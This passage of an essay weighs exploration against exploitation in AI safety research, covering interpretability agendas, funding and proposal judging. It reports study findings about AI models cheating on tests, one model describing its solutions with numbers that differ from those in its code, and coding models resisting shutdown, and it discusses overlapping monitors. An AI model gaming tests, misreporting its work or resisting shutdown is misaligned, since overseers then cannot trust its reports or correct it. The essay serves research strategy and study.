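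Lindsey's team has had success with a looser approach. In a project on the "Assistant" character that chatbots adopt, researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. They thought of practical tests only after that, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if it had begun with a proxy task. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because the team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover.

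### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding a model can settle questions that its behavior leaves open, such as whether it is behaving well only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will keep working, or at least to get a warning before it fails.

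Gao agreed that a field needs feedback but thought that ambitious work already has it. Researchers can propose a circuit, a small part of a model that is supposed to explain some behavior, then disable everything else and see whether the behavior remains. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than 1,500 channels, which are small units within the relevant parts of a model. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones.

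Like the astronomers' calculations in Kuhn's argument, these tests can show researchers that they are wrong, because a proposed circuit implies a definite result. Google DeepMind's team thinks ambitious research should have to show results on practical tasks, like other research, while Gao is willing to accept progress in understanding for its own sake, at least for now. If understanding becomes useful only when it is nearly complete, practical tests will undervalue it until then, much as the disk-drive makers' standards undervalued small drives.

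People can doubt that ambitious interpretability is achievable and still want someone to pursue it. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Yet this reader liked most of the ambitious agendas and thought many of them more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems.

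Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected more broadly in a comment on the DeepMind team's announcement that scientists can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both could be right, since a few breakthroughs may matter more than many small steps, while pursuing one may still be a poor bet for any particular researcher.

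### Exploring problems with familiar methods

By March's definitions, the DeepMind team's change was both exploration and exploitation. The team gave up an aim it had years of practice pursuing and moved to unfamiliar problems, such as odd behavior in the records of a new model's training. But it chose problems that suit its existing skills, and it tries established methods before inventing new ones. This is close to Lavie and colleagues' recommendation that firms explore in one area of their work while exploiting in another.

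The team describes the choice between persisting and moving on as "fundamentally a question of explore-exploit". Its time limit discourages long searches but encourages frequent ones, so a team that follows it may try many more ideas than one that spends three years on a single ambitious method. March counts both "experimentation" and "risk taking" as exploration, but the time limit increases experimentation while reducing risk taking.

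For the field as a whole, the change could be an example of the drift March described, since a leading team moved from distant, uncertain rewards to nearer ones. The team replies that researchers drift the other way, and it expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven science because many researchers enjoy it most. March's argument depends on people repeating what brings quick rewards, and a scientist may find an elegant but useless result as rewarding as a useful one. The team admits it can't easily tell whether too many people work on reverse engineering.

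A yearly list of public research in technical AI safety gives a rough picture of the field. It groups about 800 links from 2025 into dozens of agendas, some of which appear below.

| Agenda | Publications listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to find their weaknesses | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 44 |
| Testing what models can do | 34 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 33 |
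| Getting safe work from models that may be hostile | 22 |
| Mathematical foundations of agency | 10 |
| Debate between AI systems | 6 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

These numbers give only weak support to the DeepMind team's view that its new approach was neglected. The list has separate entries for steering models through their internal activity (15 publications) and for detecting lies (11), and much of that work is pragmatic too. Publication counts are also a poor measure of effort. The compilers estimate that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on improving models' behavior by adjusting them during or after training, yet the list has only 18 publications for that agenda.

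The compilers are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. Someone from one of the listed groups complained that the titles given for its three publications seemed to be made up, although the links were correct. The compilers also say that they mostly miss early-stage work that is hard to describe. Exploratory work is often like this, so the list probably makes the field seem more committed to established agendas than it is.

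### Leaving research, or funding many kinds of it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made a more drastic change than the DeepMind team. It had spent years on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In 2020 it reported that its main research program of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They hoped for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

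Poor results drove MIRI to search for something new, as Levinthal and March would expect. Campaigning for governments to slow AI development was exploration for an organization whose main skill was mathematics. But MIRI also hoped to extend the time left for research, whereas the gambler in the bandit problem has to accept the number of tries left. A successful campaign would give every safety researcher more time, including those whose agendas MIRI considers hopeless. If it fails, the field will have lost some of its few specialists in the theory of agents.

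The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, funds many lines of research at once. It began with about £15 million and invited proposals from fields including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. A single laboratory could not do all of these well, because each takes years of training. A funder can pay separate groups to specialize in one each, without getting them to agree on which is best.

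A fund of this kind is like an investor who backs ten risky AI companies, except that its successes will be harder to recognize. The investor can wait to see which company makes money, but a funder of safety research may have to decide whether to renew a grant before anyone has built the systems that the research is meant to make safe.

### How much time is left

A short deadline favors exploitation because it leaves little time to use what exploration finds. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. If AGI comes that soon, the team expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current models, so methods that work now have a better chance of working then. If AGI takes longer, there is more time to develop new methods and more need for them.

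To illustrate how these considerations combine with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that dangerous AI arrives soon and a 40% chance that it arrives late enough for researchers to complete a new agenda. Suppose also that present methods have a 30% chance of working if dangerous AI arrives soon and a 10% chance if it arrives late, while the new agenda has a 30% chance of working if researchers complete it.

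| Division of effort | Chance that something works |
|---|---|
| Everyone on present methods | 22% |
| Everyone on the new agenda | 12% |
| Half on each, if half the staff do as well as all of them | 33% |
| Half on each, if halving the staff halves each chance | 17% |

A short deadline is more likely in this example, but the field still does best to divide its effort if extra people add little to an established method, as with Kitcher's chemists. If each researcher adds as much as the last, the field should consolidate. A safety organization deciding whether to start something new should therefore consider how much its next ten employees would add to its existing work, as well as when AGI will arrive. A small organization can check whether others are covering the rest, and shouldn't assume that they are.

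The horizon may also be better measured in years of work than in calendar time. Another reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested that an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. If AI agents could do eight of those ten years of work in a few months, a three-year deadline would leave enough time. It would then make sense to start slow agendas now so that the agents can continue them.

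So far, however, agents have helped most with problems that already have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small models to reduce ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The agents could test each idea with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, but few new agendas allow such quick, small tests.

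This could lead safety organizations to do more and more of what they can measure. It could also free people to work on everything else, as frmsaul (2026) hopes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, which calls for the field to build many more tasks with a numerical score. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising and work on questions that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

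### When success on today's models misleads

In the earlier bandit example, a new method failed on its first try and looked worse than it was. An established safety method may have the opposite problem and look better than it is. Researchers normally discover this by continuing to use the method, but with a dangerous AI system, the failure that reveals the problem could be the disaster the method was supposed to prevent.

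Results can go out of date quickly. In November 2026 a researcher reported that models often keep cheating on tasks even when they are obviously being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 within days, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that this no longer held. Telling the new model in the prompt that the task measured behavior reduced its cheating from 34% to 7% in one environment. The same line had reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

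On a wider set of tests for cheating, Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest. Its cheating rate was close to 0% in almost every environment, and two exceptions brought its average to about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. peralice at first thought that the grading software was wrong about the remaining cases, but a closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a team that had adopted a method because it brought the cheating rate close to zero could easily have blamed the grading software too, and not looked again.

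The shutdown result did not fully hold for other models either. When the research group Palisade gave the DeepMind team's clearer instruction to some of OpenAI's coding models, they still occasionally resisted shutdown. *AI in 2025 gestalt* warns that a bigger change, to a new kind of AI, could make much of the safety work on transformers irrelevant, though it adds that some methods have proved surprisingly robust.

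Each new model lets researchers test which methods still work. Chen and colleagues made a modest start by checking that their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A laboratory could go further by applying the same unchanged method to each new release and recording when it fails. After five releases, it would know something about how long its methods tend to last. It still would not know whether they would work on a model much more capable than any before it, and that uncertainty is the best reason to pursue other agendas at the same time.

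Doubt about current methods is a reason to explore across the field, but not to experiment with deployed systems. As in March's model of competition, a wider spread of results makes very bad results more likely, and for a company running a powerful AI system, a very bad result could be a catastrophe. Such a company should prefer methods that rarely fail, and that fail in ways it understands. A failed research project usually wastes only time and money, so the company can insist on reliability in what it deploys and still fund research that will probably not work.

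Each system can also be reliable without all of them using the same protection. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions for unrelated reasons, only 1% will get past both. If both monitors rely on the same idea, they may miss mostly the same actions, and nearly 10% could get past both. Rules that require every company to use the best current method could raise the average standard but make it more likely that all the systems fail together. A regulator could instead set the level of protection and let companies reach it in different ways, although it would then have more methods to check.

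### Who can tell a good proposal

Any organization that pursues several research directions needs someone to choose them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

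Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Discussion did not help in general, since a researcher's preferences afterward matched those of the other pair of researchers 49% of the time. But agreement rose to 68% when researchers said after discussion that they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their test from such judgments and kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

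The 77% therefore describes easy cases, but a funder also has to decide hard ones. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than those a funder receives. The researchers also spent only about six minutes on each proposal before the discussion, which a reader of *TASTE* thought was too little to form a considered opinion. More time might bring more agreement, but some disagreements were about whether a technique would work at all, and another hour of reading might not settle those.

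The best-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs. A model that guessed would do that well about 3% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so one such score could be luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which makes luck less likely. Strength at other work seems to help little, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

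Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Their estimates changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs when the researchers removed the question.

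However, if the ten researchers share a prejudice against some kind of work, a model that learns to match them will share it too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals came from six models, which worked in four areas of research and were given only literature available by 2025. The models found the topics that researchers took up but rarely their specific approaches. This comparison still rewards matching what scientists do, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities.

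For now, a funder can't leave the choice to a model or put much trust in a single expert. If it averages many reviewers' scores, it will tend to fund proposals that nobody dislikes, which may well belong to established agendas. It could instead let each reviewer choose one project outright and explain the choice. Some choices would be bad, but the projects would vary more, and after each new generation of models the funder could check which reviewers' choices had held up.
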